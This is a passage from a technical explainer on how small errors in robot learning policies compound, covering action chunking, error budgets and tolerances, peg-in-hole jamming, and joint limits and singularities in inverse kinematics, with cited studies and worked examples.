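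Lifting any one of the restrictions on the imitator defeats this construction. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler system that multiplies the deviation by either +ρ or −ρ at each step, where ρ is known but the sign is not. If ρ is 1.1, the policy can alternate between adding and subtracting 1.1 times the deviation. One of the two cancels the deviation exactly, so a 1 mm error reaches at most 2.2 mm before it disappears. A policy with memory could instead infer the sign from the first step. Even simple imitation avoids exponential growth if the demonstrations cover enough of the states around the expert's path.

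Most VLAs output action chunks, so they already fall outside the main theorem. Whether chunks actually prevent the growth is a separate question.

### Action chunks and disturbed demonstrations

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that executing actions in chunks, each a fixed series of commands, prevents errors from compounding under certain conditions. The robot must be stable without feedback from the policy, so that a deviation fades while a chunk plays out. The policy must also be stable on some model of the robot, though this model need not be accurate. If the chunks are long enough, the robot's total error is then at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, however long the task lasts.

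As a rough example, suppose the policy's wrong responses double any deviation each time it computes new actions, while the robot's own stability shrinks the deviation by 10% a step. If the policy recomputes at every step, the deviation is multiplied by 1.8 each step. If it recomputes every seven steps, the deviation doubles once and then shrinks by 52%, ending slightly smaller than it started. The chunk length needed grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system, so fairly short chunks can be enough.

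Their second theorem covers robots that are not stable by themselves. While the expert demonstrates, software adds random noise to the commands that reach the robot but records the commands the expert intended. The data then include the expert's recoveries from small deviations. If half of the demonstrations contain this noise, the error grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. The theorem assumes smooth dynamics and an expert that keeps the robot stable.

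The researchers tested chunking on a simulated arm that hangs up a tool. They trained policies on 50 or 100 successful runs by an expert policy and measured success over 150 runs per setting. Executing several actions from each chunk raised success far more than predicting long chunks and executing only the first action, but very long chunks lowered success again. On a simulated two-legged runner, which had no low-level controller to stabilise it, chunking made performance much worse. Noisy demonstrations helped the runner about as much as methods that repeatedly return to the expert for corrections, but recording the noisy commands instead of the intended ones ruined the result.

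None of these theorems measures physical harm. Zhang and colleagues add up the squared distance from the expert's states and actions, cap it at each step and average it over runs. By that measure, a 5 cm detour through empty air is worse than a 5 mm detour into the glass, and a rare large deviation can barely change the average. The bounds also contain constants that the paper does not estimate for any real arm, so an engineer cannot convert them into millimetres. Even if the error stays within its bound, the arm can still hit something when that bound is larger than the arm's clearance.

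Researchers also disagree about why chunks help. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, attribute much of the benefit to old observations. An image from several steps ago shows a robot that has had less time to drift, so the image looks more like the training data. They tested this with policies that choose a new action at every step but base it on an image from either a fixed or a random number of steps earlier. The table gives success rates for 90 simulated household tasks and two precise assembly tasks.

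| Tasks | New action from the current image | Action chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

A fixed delay is enough on LIBERO-90 but falls well short on Tool Hang. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that a chunked policy also benefits from combining predictions made at many delays, much as averaging several forecasts often beats a single one. The delayed policies here had learned which action should follow an old image, so these results are consistent with the finding that computing delays reduce success.

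Their theory gives chunked and delayed policies the same worst-case limit. For smooth systems in general, a policy that uses the current state can multiply its error by about 2^H over H steps, while a chunk or delay of k steps reduces this to about (k+1)^(H/k). With H = 100 and k = 25, the reduced factor is still about 460,000. If the commands are absolute positions that the arm reaches almost at once, the two factors are on the order of H² and H²/k, or 10,000 and 400. The form of the command therefore matters at least as much as the chunk length.

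### Growth rates in simulated tasks

Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, directly estimated how fast errors grow or shrink in 12 simulated manipulation tasks. At each chosen state, Goyal changed one action by a random amount about as large as the policy's usual prediction error, replayed the remaining actions unchanged, and compared the result with an undisturbed run over 24 steps. A state counted as stable if the fitted trend showed the deviation shrinking by at least half over those steps, and as unstable if it showed the deviation at least doubling. In both cases, the direction of the trend had to be statistically clear.

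In every task, at most 5.5% of the states along the recorded demonstrations were stable. Between 3% and 31% were unstable, depending on the task, and most of the rest changed too little to count as either. The chunking theorem assumes that the robot damps deviations at a fixed rate everywhere, but Goyal found clear damping in very few of these states.

The deviation grew mostly in the early steps and then levelled off. When measured over only the first eight steps, 40 to 85% of the states were unstable. In the six tasks where trained policies produced chunks of eight actions, the median growth was about 5 to 12% a step, so the growth factor per step, a, is close to 1.1 at first and then falls towards 1. Some of the early growth may just reflect the arm taking several steps to respond to the altered command.

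Goyal also let the policy choose a new action at every step after the error. This often stopped the deviation from clearly growing but rarely made it shrink. There were almost no states where the error grew without this feedback and shrank with it. The policies had learned from successful demonstrations, which contain few examples of recovery. Frequent replanning is therefore not a reliable way to correct small errors, at least for policies trained this way.

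### Reacting within a chunk

A robot that doesn't correct its own small deviations during a chunk also doesn't respond to changes around it. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the arm executed 32 actions at 20 per second, which left it without feedback for 1.6 seconds. A person's hand moving at 1 m/s travels 1.6 m in that time. Even during the shorter stretches that Physical Intelligence's robots execute, the hand travels 30 to 50 cm. A delayed policy issues new commands at every step, but it has the same weakness because it bases them on old images.

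Shorter chunks let the robot respond sooner, but they also give the policy more chances to respond wrongly to its own deviations. Zhang and colleagues find that chunks beyond the necessary length add little stability, which favours the shortest chunk that keeps errors under control. They did not test such chunks with a moving obstacle. Even a policy that receives a new image at every step may react badly to a hand in its path if the demonstrations contained no hands. A robot that replans quickly therefore still needs a separate check that can stop the arm in the middle of a chunk.

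### Drift and isolated failures

Drift can build up from errors that would each be harmless alone. For example, fifty errors of 1 mm can move the cup into the glass. An isolated failure, such as a wrong token that sends the hand 60 cm off course, can happen in a run that was accurate until then. Stabilising the system limits drift, but isolated failures become rarer only if the policy produces fewer invalid actions or something catches them before the robot moves.

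Even when failures are rare and isolated, a long run is likely to contain at least one. If each action has a 99.9% chance of being valid, given that all the earlier ones were, the chance of 1,000 valid actions in a row is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. At 50 actions per second, 1,000 actions take 20 seconds. For 99% of such runs to be flawless, only about one action in 100,000 can be invalid.

Soh and Lim prove a related limit on whole tasks, which they call the horizon barrier. They count an action as progress if it is physically valid and leaves the goal reachable in the remaining steps. Let γ be the highest chance of choosing such an action from any state where the goal is still reachable. The chance of completing a task of T steps is at most γ^T. With γ = 0.999 and 1,000 steps, the robot succeeds in at most 37% of runs. The proof multiplies the chance of progress at each step given that all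 earlier steps made progress, so it does not require failures to be independent.

The lemma puts an upper limit on the chance of success and does not predict accidents. A missed grasp counts as a failure only if there is no time left to try again, and a robot that safely runs out of time counts as a failure just like one that breaks the glass. The limit also depends on what counts as one action. If the 1,000 actions are grouped into 40 chunks of 25 and each chunk has a 99.9% chance of making progress, the limit rises to 96%.

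An average error rate per action can mislead if errors cluster. Suppose 99.9% of actions are valid across 1,000 runs of 1,000 actions each. If the invalid actions are spread at random, about 630 runs contain at least one. If they all come from a single run in which the camera was knocked out of place, the other 999 runs contain none. The average is the same in both cases, so estimating how often a robot fails requires counting whole runs as well as individual actions.

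## How do tolerances decide whether an error matters?

Tolerance is how far an action can deviate from the ideal one before the result is unsafe or the task fails. A 4 mm error in placing a cup does no harm when the cup has 2 cm of free space beside it, but the same error lands the cup on the rim of a holder with 2 mm to spare. The tolerance has to cover the model's error as well as errors from the camera, the arm and the estimate of where objects are.

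### Accuracy and repeatability

An arm that returns to the same target 30 times stops at 30 slightly different points. ISO's *Manipulating industrial robots* (1998), the international standard for measuring robot arm performance, calls the average of these points the barycentre. Accuracy is the distance from the barycentre to the target, and repeatability describes how tightly the points cluster around the barycentre. An arm that always stops 1 mm to the left of the target has poor accuracy but may have excellent repeatability.

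To calculate repeatability, engineers take the average distance of the points from the barycentre and add three standard deviations (a measure of spread) of that distance. Tobuschat, Duenser and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Calibration Framework for High-Accuracy Articulated Robot Kinematics*, did this for a large KUKA industrial arm and got 6.26 + 3 × 2.75, or about 14.5 micrometres, well below the manufacturer's figure of 60 micrometres. They had warmed the arm up for about five hours and subtracted a slow drift that followed the room's temperature overnight. A robot at work usually has no such correction, so the positions it reaches can shift slightly between morning and afternoon.

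Robohub's *Measuring position repeatability of industrial robots* (2014) reports that repeatability is the only positioning figure in most manufacturers' brochures, and that it ranges from 0.01 to 0.1 mm. Tests on two small industrial arms gave averages close to the brochure values, but for some hand orientations one arm's figure rose from 0.02 to 0.04 mm. Cheap research arms can be far less repeatable. *A low-cost and lightweight 6 DoF bimanual arm* (2025) reports a repeatability of 2.63 mm.

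Accuracy is usually much poorer than repeatability. In *Absolute Accuracy & Robot Calibration*, a talk from Boeing, Freeman (2025) asks why off-the-shelf robots seem unable to get more accurate than about 1 mm. Calibration can reduce the error by replacing the nominal dimensions in the arm's software with measured ones. Nubiola Batlle, in *Contribution to Improving the Accuracy of Serial Robots*, cut the average error in the distance between two points from 1.06 to 0.40 mm. On the KUKA arm, Tobuschat and colleagues got the average error down to 0.10 mm by correcting the geometry alone, and to 0.027 mm by also modelling bending, thermal expansion and imperfect gears.

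A conventional factory robot can work without good accuracy. A technician moves the arm to the right place and records the joint angles, so any constant error is included in the recording. A VLA computes a new target for each scene. It may learn to compensate for the constant errors of the arm used to record its training data, but a second arm of the same type has different errors.

Published accuracy figures may not reveal this problem. As Freeman points out, the ISO standard lets testers of taught robots drive the arm to a position, measure it and use the measurement as the commanded position. An arm that is 1 mm off everywhere then gets an excellent score because it returns to the same wrong place. An older American standard instead compared the achieved position with the commanded one.

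### An error budget for one motion

An error budget lists every source of error in a motion and compares the total with the space available. The one below is for setting the cup down beside the glass and counts only errors along the line between them. The 1 mm for the arm is based on Freeman's figure, and the other values are assumptions.

| Source | What goes wrong | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
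| Arm calibration | The hand is not quite where the joint angles imply | 1 mm |
| Camera calibration | The camera points 0.2 degrees away from its recorded direction, at an object 0.6 m away | 2 mm |
| Model | The VLA outputs a slightly wrong target | 3 mm |
| Tracking | The joints have not fully reached the target | 1 mm |
| Object position | The glass is not quite where the model locates it | 2 mm |

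If every error pointed towards the glass, they would add up to 9 mm. Independent errors partly cancel, so their combined standard deviation is the square root of the sum of their squared standard deviations (the root-sum-square), which is √(1 + 4 + 9 + 1 + 4) = √19, or 4.4 mm. If the errors follow a bell curve, the cup would touch the glass about twice in a million attempts with a gap of 2 cm, and about once in eight with a gap of 5 mm.

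Because the errors are squared before they are added, the largest error contributes the most to the total. Halving the model's error lowers the total from 4.4 to 3.5 mm, while a perfect arm would lower it only to 4.2 mm. An expensive arm therefore does little to improve a robot's accuracy when most of the error comes from the model or camera.

Root-sum-square can underestimate the combined error when errors share a cause or stay constant. At any one spot on the table, each calibration error is roughly the same on every attempt. If both push the cup towards the glass, they reduce the 5 mm gap to 2 mm before any random error occurs. The other three errors combine to 3.7 mm, so the cup now touches the glass in about 30% of attempts. Shared errors can also cancel. If the hand and the glass are both in the camera's view, a small shift of the camera moves both in the image by a similar amount,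 and the measured distance between them stays nearly correct.

Engineers can measure some of these entries separately. In *Laser-Tracker-Assisted Camera-to-Robot Calibration for Mobile Robots* (2026), a robot's camera photographed a point from 30 robot positions. A laser tracker had measured the point's true position, so the researchers could calculate how far it lay from the line of sight that the calibration predicted. A mobile robot also needs an entry for its base. *A quantitative investigation for deployment of mobile collaborative robots in high-value manufacturing* (2024) found that one platform's own estimate of its movement agreed with a laser tracker to within 2 mm with its mapping switched on, but was much less reliable when it used only its wheel sensors. If a safety filter keeps the cup a fixed distance from the glass, that distance must also be subtracted from the same 2 cm.

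### From clearance to failures per 1,000 attempts

Now suppose the robot has to lower the cup into a round holder, so it can miss in any horizontal direction. The errors on the two horizontal axes are independent and Gaussian (they follow a bell curve), each with standard deviation σ. If the clearance radius is R, the chance of a miss is:

probability of a miss = exp(−R² / 2σ²)

| Error on each axis (σ) | Clearance radius (R) | Share of attempts that miss | Misses per 1,000 attempts |
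|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 2.5 mm | 46% | 458 |
| 2 mm | 5 mm | 4.4% | 44 |
| 1 mm | 5 mm | about 4 in a million | 0.004 |

The miss rate depends only on the ratio of clearance to error, and is very sensitive to it. With a 5 mm clearance, halving the error makes misses almost 12,000 times rarer. A robot that places 1,000 cups a day would go from 44 misses a day to one about every nine months.

Real robots usually miss more often than the table shows, because their errors don't follow a bell curve centered on the target. A constant offset of 3 mm in one direction raises the last row from 0.004 to about 31 misses per 1,000.

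Heavy tails, meaning large errors that occur more often than a bell curve predicts, have a similar effect. Suppose the error on each axis has a standard deviation of 1 mm in 99% of attempts, but 5 mm in the other 1%, when a reflection distorts the camera's reading. The robot then misses about 6 times per 1,000. The overall standard deviation is only 1.1 mm, and a bell curve with that spread would predict 0.04 misses per 1,000. Wrong action tokens also cause rare, large errors like these.

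An average error is therefore a poor basis for choosing a clearance. Even on the KUKA arm, in a controlled test with no AI model or camera, the largest error after geometric calibration was 0.38 mm, nearly four times the average.

### The precision barrier

Contact tasks often require several numbers to be right at once. To grip a mug from the side, the hand must be level, face the mug and be the right distance from its centre. It can vary freely only in its height and its position around the mug. Soh and Lim describe the safe actions in such tasks as a thin tube around a surface of ideal actions, within the much larger space of everything the model could output. Their precision barrier limits the chance of landing in the tube:

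probability of a safe action ≤ C × δ^(d−k) × p

- d is how many numbers make up one action.
- k is the number of directions in which the ideal action can vary freely.
- δ is the tolerance, which sets the radius of the tube.
- C is a constant that depends on the size and shape of the ideal surface.
- p is the highest probability density that the model gives to any action in the tube.

In the cup holder example, an action is a horizontal position, so d is 2. Only one position is ideal, so k is 0 and C is π. Suppose the clearance is 0.5 mm and the model's error is 2 mm on each axis. The density then peaks at 1/(2π × 2²), or about 0.04 per square millimetre, and the limit is π × 0.5² × 0.04, or about 3.1%. The exact formula from the previous section also gives 3.1%. Halving the clearance to 0.25 mm cuts the limit to a quarter, because d − k is 2.

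In Soh and Lim's mug example, each action has seven numbers and two free directions, so d − k is 5. Halving the tolerance then divides the limit by 32, unless the model concentrates its actions more tightly. This limit applies even when the safe actions form one connected group, unlike the topological barrier, which needs separate groups.

A model that turns random noise into actions can concentrate them in two ways. It can collapse, squeezing a wide range of noise values into a small range of actions, or fold, mapping many separate ranges of noise onto the same actions. A model that does neither must hallucinate, because too many of its actions fall outside the tube. The paper calls this choice a trilemma and expresses it as a requirement:

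N × s^(−d) ≥ (1 − η) / (C × ρ) × δ^(−(d−k))

N is the number of noise values that lead to the same action, and s is the smallest factor by which the model scales a small change in noise, so a small s means strong collapse. The acceptable share of unsafe actions is η, and the peak density of the noise is ρ. As δ shrinks, the right-hand side grows without limit, so either N must grow or s must shrink.

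Many VLAs generate actions by flow matching, in which every step is reversible. In theory such a model cannot fold, so N is 1 and the model has to collapse. For 98% of attempts to hit the 0.5 mm holder, s must be at most 0.36 mm per unit of noise according to the formula. Meeting this limit is necessary but not sufficient. For a bell curve, the exact limit is 0.18 mm, compared with 2 mm in the example above. Soh and Lim note that strong collapse makes the noise a poor set of coordinates for optimising the model.

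Refining an action over several steps spreads the collapse across them, and the minimum number of steps grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. If no step shrinks any direction to less than 80% of its size, each halving of the mug task's tolerance adds about 2.2 steps to the minimum, and a tenfold reduction adds 7.4. This suggests a drawback for faster samplers that release their first action after a single step, since that step has to do all the shrinking.

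Soh and Lim trained a flow-matching model and a diffusion model on artificial examples of ideal mug grasps, then generated new grasps from each and measured their distance from the ideal surface. The share of hallucinated grasps rose sharply as the tolerance tightened. When the models used more refinement steps, each step contracted the generated grasps less. The experiment used no robot, and the distances combine positions with angles, so the results do not convert into millimetres. Still, the models missed the ideal surface even without camera errors or unfamiliar scenes.

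Executing actions in chunks makes precise contact harder, because several actions in a row have to stay inside the tube. The paper suggests correcting the model's output instead, using touch or a low-level controller to move each action back onto the surface of feasible contacts. Assembly engineers have used mechanical versions of this correction for decades.

### Jamming and wedging

The standard example in assembly research is a round peg entering a round hole. In his MIT lecture notes *Rigid Part Mating*, Whitney (2004) describes how the peg first slides down any bevel at the mouth of the hole, then touches the wall at one point, and then, if tilted, at two. Most problems occur during two-point contact.

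Whitney measures the fit by the clearance ratio c, the difference between the hole and peg diameters divided by the hole diameter. A peg can enter only if its tilt is below about √(2c) radians. Once inside, it can wedge if its tilt exceeds c/μ when two-point contact begins, where μ is the coefficient of friction. The table gives these limits for a 10 mm hole and a μ of 0.2.

| Difference in diameter | Largest tilt at which the peg can enter | Tilt above which it can wedge |
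|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 26° | 29°, so it cannot wedge |
| 0.1 mm | 8.1° | 2.9° |
| 0.01 mm | 2.6° | 0.3° |

Making the fit ten times tighter cuts the entry limit to about a third but the wedging limit to a tenth. The peg can therefore enter a tight hole at many tilts where it can get stuck. Lubrication helps. If it lowers μ to 0.1, the wedging limit for the 0.1 mm fit doubles to 5.7 degrees.

In wedging, the two contact forces press against each other through the peg, and friction holds it in place no matter how hard the robot pushes. Lan, Castellani and colleagues (2023), in *On the correctness of using two-dimensional representations*, note that in severe cases the peg cannot move further without damaging the parts. A robot that pushes harder on a stuck peg makes this damage more likely.

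Jamming, by contrast, happens when the robot pushes in the wrong direction or off-centre, so too little of its force acts along the hole to overcome friction. Under Whitney's conditions, a push parallel to the peg but off its axis jams it when the offset exceeds the insertion depth divided by 2μ. With a μ of 0.2, the limit is 2.5 mm at a depth of 1 mm and 5 mm at a depth of 2 mm, so the peg jams most easily in the first millimetre or two. Changing the direction of the force usually frees a jammed peg (Lim, 2022, *On disengaging a peg from a hole*).

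These rules treat the peg as two-dimensional, but on a real robot the tilt and the sideways error rarely lie in the same plane. Lan and colleagues show that the two-dimensional model can give wrong predictions about jamming, and that the extra sideways error makes wedging less likely. The limits in the table therefore show roughly how tolerance changes with fit and friction, but a particular peg may behave differently.

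### Chamfers, compliance and touch

Whitney argues that preventing errors is worthwhile for large movements but not for fine ones. For fine movements, engineers should expect errors and design the parts and the robot so that assembly succeeds despite them.

The simplest fix is a chamfer, a bevelled edge around the hole that guides the peg inwards. The 10 mm hole is 0.1 mm wider than the peg, which leaves 0.05 mm on each side. Without a chamfer, a robot with an error of 0.5 mm on each axis lines up the peg with the hole in about 0.5% of attempts. With a chamfer 1 mm wide, the peg lands on the hole or the bevel in 89% of attempts.

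The slope of the chamfer affects how much work the robot must do. Hennessey (1982), in *Compliant Part Mating and Minimum Energy Chamfer Design*, compared three aluminium chamfers. One flatter than the calculated best slope took 29% more energy to cross, and a steeper one took 18% more.

A chamfer works only if the peg can move sideways when the slope pushes it. A stiff arm instead holds its commanded position and presses the peg into the slope. Schimmels and Peshkin warn in *Admittance Matrix Design for Force Guided Assembly* that under position control, even a small misalignment can damage the parts, the robot or both.

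The arm cannot easily make the sideways correction itself. In an example from Whitney, a peg moves at 25 cm per second with an error of 1.3 mm. To follow the chamfer, the arm would have to move sideways with frequency components of up to 50 cycles a second, which Whitney considers impossible for an arm of practical reach because it has too much mass. A VLA that outputs 50 actions a second could not specify such a movement either.

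Springs can correct a peg's misalignment without any computing. In the mid-1970s, researchers at the Draper Laboratory in Massachusetts invented the remote center compliance, a flexible mount between the robot's wrist and gripper that makes the peg behave as if the robot held it by its tip. A sideways force at the tip then shifts the peg without tilting it, and a twist turns it without shifting it. In Whitney's experiments, almost no insertion force remained after the peg had crossed the chamfer. The device prevents jamming, but whether the peg wedges still depends on the tilt, the fit and the friction. A flexible hand can have a similar effect. In *Towards Generalized Robot Assembly* (2023), the fingers of a compliant hand slipped into a new grip when the force became too high, which helped free jammed parts.

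Touch sensing lets a robot actively correct its movement. Schimmels and Peshkin design a rule that converts each measured contact force into a corrective motion. They prove that, without friction, such a rule can guide a part into any fixture that fully determines its position. Friction makes this harder because it obscures the relationship between the force and the misalignment. Whitney explains that a soft robot produces weak force signals and has an uncertain position, while a stiff one produces strong signals but may become unstable.

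Compliance also uses up part of the error budget. If the whole arm has a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, a cable dragging on it with 2 newtons pulls the hand 4 mm off target. In the budget for the cup, that would raise the tracking error from 1 to 4 mm and the total from 4.4 to 5.8 mm. It can therefore be better to put the flexibility in the wrist, and only in the directions the task needs.

All these methods use contact to correct the error, so they can help a robot fit the cup into its holder but can't help it avoid touching the glass on the way. A compliant arm pushes the glass more gently if it brushes against it, but the total error must still fit within the 2 cm gap to avoid contact.

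## How do small commands drive a robot into its joint limits?

The 2 cm gap beside the cup limits how far off the hand can be, but each joint in the arm also has limits on its speed and angle. A small hand movement can require a joint to exceed either limit, depending largely on the arm's posture.

### The Jacobian and singularities

The Jacobian is a table that relates joint speeds to hand speed. Each column shows how fast the hand moves in each direction when one joint turns at 1 radian per second and the others stay still. Consider an arm that moves in a flat plane and has a shoulder, an elbow and two links of 0.5 m each. With the elbow 60 degrees away from straight, the Jacobian is:

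| Direction of hand motion | Shoulder turns at 1 rad/s | Elbow straightens at 1 rad/s |
|---|---|---|
| Outward from the shoulder | 0 | 0.25 m/s |
| Sideways | 0.87 m/s | −0.43 m/s |

To move the hand outward at 5 cm/s, the elbow has to straighten at 0.05/0.25 = 0.2 rad/s. The shoulder turns at half that speed to cancel the sideways motion. As the arm straightens, the elbow moves the hand outward less and less. For a bend of b, the elbow speed needed is:

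elbow speed = 0.05 / (0.5 × sin(b/2))

This gives 2.3 rad/s at a bend of 5 degrees and 11.5 rad/s at 1 degree. When the arm is straight, both entries in the outward row are zero, so the hand cannot move outward at any joint speed. A posture in which the hand loses a direction of motion is called a singularity. Mecademic, a maker of small industrial arms, describes it as a physical blockage, not an abstract mathematical problem.

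If the elbow had the 2.62 rad/s speed limit of a Franka Research 3, the 5 cm/s command would exceed it at bends below 4.4 degrees. The command would exceed that arm's acceleration limit of 10 rad/s² earlier, at about 9 degrees. Franka Robotics also lowers the speed limit as a joint approaches the end of its range, to leave room for braking. By its formula, when the elbow is 0.1 radian from the end of its range, it may move towards that end at only 0.54 rad/s.

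The burst of speed is short, because at a bend of 5 degrees the hand is less than 1 mm from full stretch and would cover that distance in about a fiftieth of a second. But even a single command over the limit makes the Franka arm abort its motion.

Position commands can cause the same problem. If the arm is fully stretched and the next target is 1 mm closer to the shoulder, the elbow has to bend by 5.1 degrees. At 50 targets a second, the elbow would have to turn at 4.5 rad/s. When the elbow is already bent by 60 degrees, moving the same 1 mm takes only about 0.2 degrees. An error that is harmless in the middle of the workspace can therefore stop the arm when it is fully stretched.

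This can happen in postures other than full stretch. In *What is a singularity?* (2018), Universal Robots also warns about the column above and below the robot's base, where a slow tool movement can require a very fast turn of the base joint. The problem can occur anywhere in the workspace if wrist joints line up. In its manual page *Singularity*, the company says the arm may stop or make very sudden, fast movements near these postures, and advises limiting the elbow's speed and acceleration.

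A VLA that outputs joint angles avoids this problem, but one that outputs hand poses depends on the inverse-kinematics solver to handle it.

### What damping trades away

Damped least squares is a common way to keep joint speeds down near a singularity. Instead of matching the requested hand velocity exactly, the solver chooses the joint speeds that minimise:

(error in hand velocity)² + λ² × (joint speeds)²

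The damping factor λ sets how heavily the solver penalizes fast joint motion. The table shows the result for the two-link arm with an outward command of 5 cm/s and λ = 0.02.

| Elbow bend | Elbow speed without damping | Elbow speed with damping | Outward hand speed with damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.20 rad/s | 0.20 rad/s | 5.0 cm/s |
| 5° | 2.3 rad/s | 1.1 rad/s | 2.4 cm/s |
| 1° | 11.5 rad/s | 0.42 rad/s | 0.2 cm/s |

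Damping removes the burst of speed, but the hand then moves more slowly than the command requires, so it falls behind its target and corrects any remaining error slowly. A larger λ makes the motion gentler but worsens this lag and extends it further from the singularity. Damping also doesn't keep the joints within their position limits, because the formula contains no joint angles.

### Stuck on the way to a reachable target

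Many inverse-kinematics solvers work in small steps, each of which reduces the distance between the hand and its target. They can get stuck when the only way to the target is a detour that first increases this distance.

Suppose the shoulder of the two-link arm cannot turn past 90 degrees, and the target is 0.87 m away in the 70-degree direction. The arm can reach the target with the shoulder at 40 degrees. Bending the elbow the opposite way would require the shoulder to be at 100 degrees, which is past the limit. If the elbow starts out bent that way, the solver turns the shoulder to 90 degrees and stalls with the hand about 7 cm from the target. To reach the target, the arm would have to straighten its elbow and bend it the other way, which would first move the hand farther away, to at least 13 cm from the target.

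*PolicyIK* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) measured how often such stalls happen on a simulated seven-joint arm. The test used 4,120 pairs of start and goal postures drawn from within the joint ranges, so every goal was reachable. Each of three standard controllers, one using damped least squares, missed the goal by more than 1 cm or 2 degrees while a joint stayed close to its limit on 34 to 35% of the pairs. A controller that the researchers trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a reward, came within 1 mm and 0.2 degrees on about 90% of the same pairs. The stalls therefore came mostly from the control method, not from the arm. They may be rarer in ordinary work, since the test drew postures from each joint's full range.

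Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem in *DexSynRefine* when they transferred human hand movements to a Franka arm with a 16-joint hand. They generated wrist and finger paths from recordings of people and placed the arm's base so that the arm could reach the wrist paths. Damped least squares still often drove a joint to its limit before the wrist reached its target, and the planner aborted.

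The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a policy that adjusts the path as the robot moves. It can shift the wrist target by up to 10 cm and 40 degrees, and each fingertip target by up to 5 cm. In the example they plot, the joints now stay well inside their limits. The reward contains no term for joint limits, so the policy probably learned to avoid them because stalling reduces the reward.

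In simulation, inverse kinematics alone succeeded in at most 5.8% of runs on any of five tasks, which included hammering and pouring from a watering can. With the policy's corrections, success rates ranged from 52.4% to 94.8%. On the physical robot, successes rose from 5 to 34 in 50 runs. Avoiding joint limits explains only part of this gain, because the policy also corrected how the fingers touched the objects. The paper does not report how many failures came from joint limits.

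### Jumps between two postures

A solver can also produce joint angles that are correct for each target but change sharply from one target to the next. When the two-link arm's elbow is bent 60 degrees, switching to the mirror-image posture leaves the hand in the same place but turns the shoulder by 60 degrees and the elbow by 120. If the two commands are 50 milliseconds apart, the elbow would have to turn at 42 rad/s.

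*MimicIK* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares such jumps with the limits of a six-joint AIRBOT arm that receives 20 commands a second. The arm's motor controllers issue a warning if a joint has to move more than 0.1 radian in one step (2 rad/s) and trigger a protective stop if it has to move more than 0.5 radian (10 rad/s).

The widely used solver Pinocchio had an average hand error of only 0.005 mm on recorded movements. But near a singularity, it output a change of 243.6 radians in one step, or about 39 full turns in 50 milliseconds. The researchers ran it without constraints, and any well-designed robot software would reject this output. With other standard solvers, though, the physical arm's wrist sometimes suddenly turned 180 degrees. If this happens beside a glass, the hand can hit the glass even if the hand's centre stays exactly on the planned path.

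A simple neural network trained on human-operated movements failed differently, with its output growing without bound in a test near singularities where each prediction became the input for the next. The output stopped being a valid number after about 16 seconds, and this happened in every training run. The network's average error on held-out recordings was 4.5 mm, slightly better than MimicIK's 4.65 mm, so accuracy on recordings was again a poor guide to stability.

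MimicIK also learned from human operators, but it generates each joint movement by refining random noise in two steps. Its training data included about 400 demonstrations of people guiding the arm out of singularities. In one movement out of a singularity, its largest step was 0.12 radian, enough to trigger a warning but well below the stop threshold. It kept the step this small by letting the hand drift slightly from its target, much as damping does.

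The drift leaves less tolerance for other errors. If MimicIK's errors point equally in all directions, an average of 4.65 mm corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3 mm along any one line. Including that in the error budget for the cup would raise the total from 4.4 to about 5.2 mm. The paper also reports a "spike rate" of 7.99%, but this appears to be the share of predictions more than 10 mm off, so it is not separate evidence of smooth motion.

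### Clipping one joint or slowing them all

When a command exceeds a joint's limit, the simplest response is to clip it, which means replacing it with the largest value allowed. Clipping each joint separately keeps every joint within its limits but can change the direction in which the hand moves.

Suppose the two-link arm has its elbow at 60 degrees and the command is to move the hand outward at 50 cm/s. The elbow has to straighten at 2 rad/s while the shoulder turns at 1 rad/s. If each joint is limited to 1 rad/s, the software can either reduce only the elbow's speed to 1 rad/s or halve both speeds.

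| Response | Elbow | Shoulder | Outward hand speed | Sideways hand speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip the elbow | 1 rad/s | 1 rad/s | 25 cm/s | 43 cm/s |
| Scale both joints | 1 rad/s | 0.5 rad/s | 25 cm/s | 0 |

The clipped command sends the hand 60 degrees off course. Within 50 milliseconds, the hand is about 2 cm to one side, enough to close the gap between the cup and the glass. If the original path was clear, clipping caused the collision. Halving all the joint speeds instead keeps them in proportion, so the arm follows the intended path at half the speed.

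Scaling does make the hand arrive late. A VLA may also perform poorly when a command moves the arm a different distance than it did in training, as in Cui and colleagues' test. Scaling does not help if a joint is already at its position limit and the movement would push it further. The only scaling factor that keeps the joint within its limit is then zero, so the arm stops.

Arms with spare joints have another option. Kazemipour, Khatib and colleagues (2022), in *Kinematic Control of Redundant Robots*, describe an algorithm that works as follows:

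1. Calculate the joint speeds for the requested hand motion.
2. For each limit these speeds exceed, calculate how much the hand would have to slow down to respect it.
3. Fix the joint that requires the greatest slowdown at its limit, and recalculate the other joints to compensate.
4. Repeat until all the speeds are within their limits.
5. If the other joints can no longer compensate, slow the hand while keeping its direction.

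In a simulation with a six-joint arm, the hand followed a straight line with almost no error except during brief slowdowns. The method keeps the hand on course by moving the rest of the arm differently, so the elbow might hit something that the original motion would have missed. The algorithm can therefore also limit the position and speed of chosen points along the arm.

Liu and colleagues tested how a controller's handling of joint limits affects a VLA. They used π0.5 to pick up groceries with a simulated arm and changed only the controller that turned its hand commands into joint motion. Grasping objects close to the arm's mount brought a shoulder joint to its limit. In these runs, a standard controller that clipped joint targets often stopped short of the commanded pose and succeeded 85.5% of the time. A manually tuned version that included the limits in its calculation succeeded 96.8%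 of the time. For objects further to the side, the success rates were almost equal, at 96.1% and 96.5%.

Including the limits was not enough by itself, though. Another hand-tuned controller also included them but used less damping. It could stall at a limit while lifting and managed only 85.9% with the close objects.

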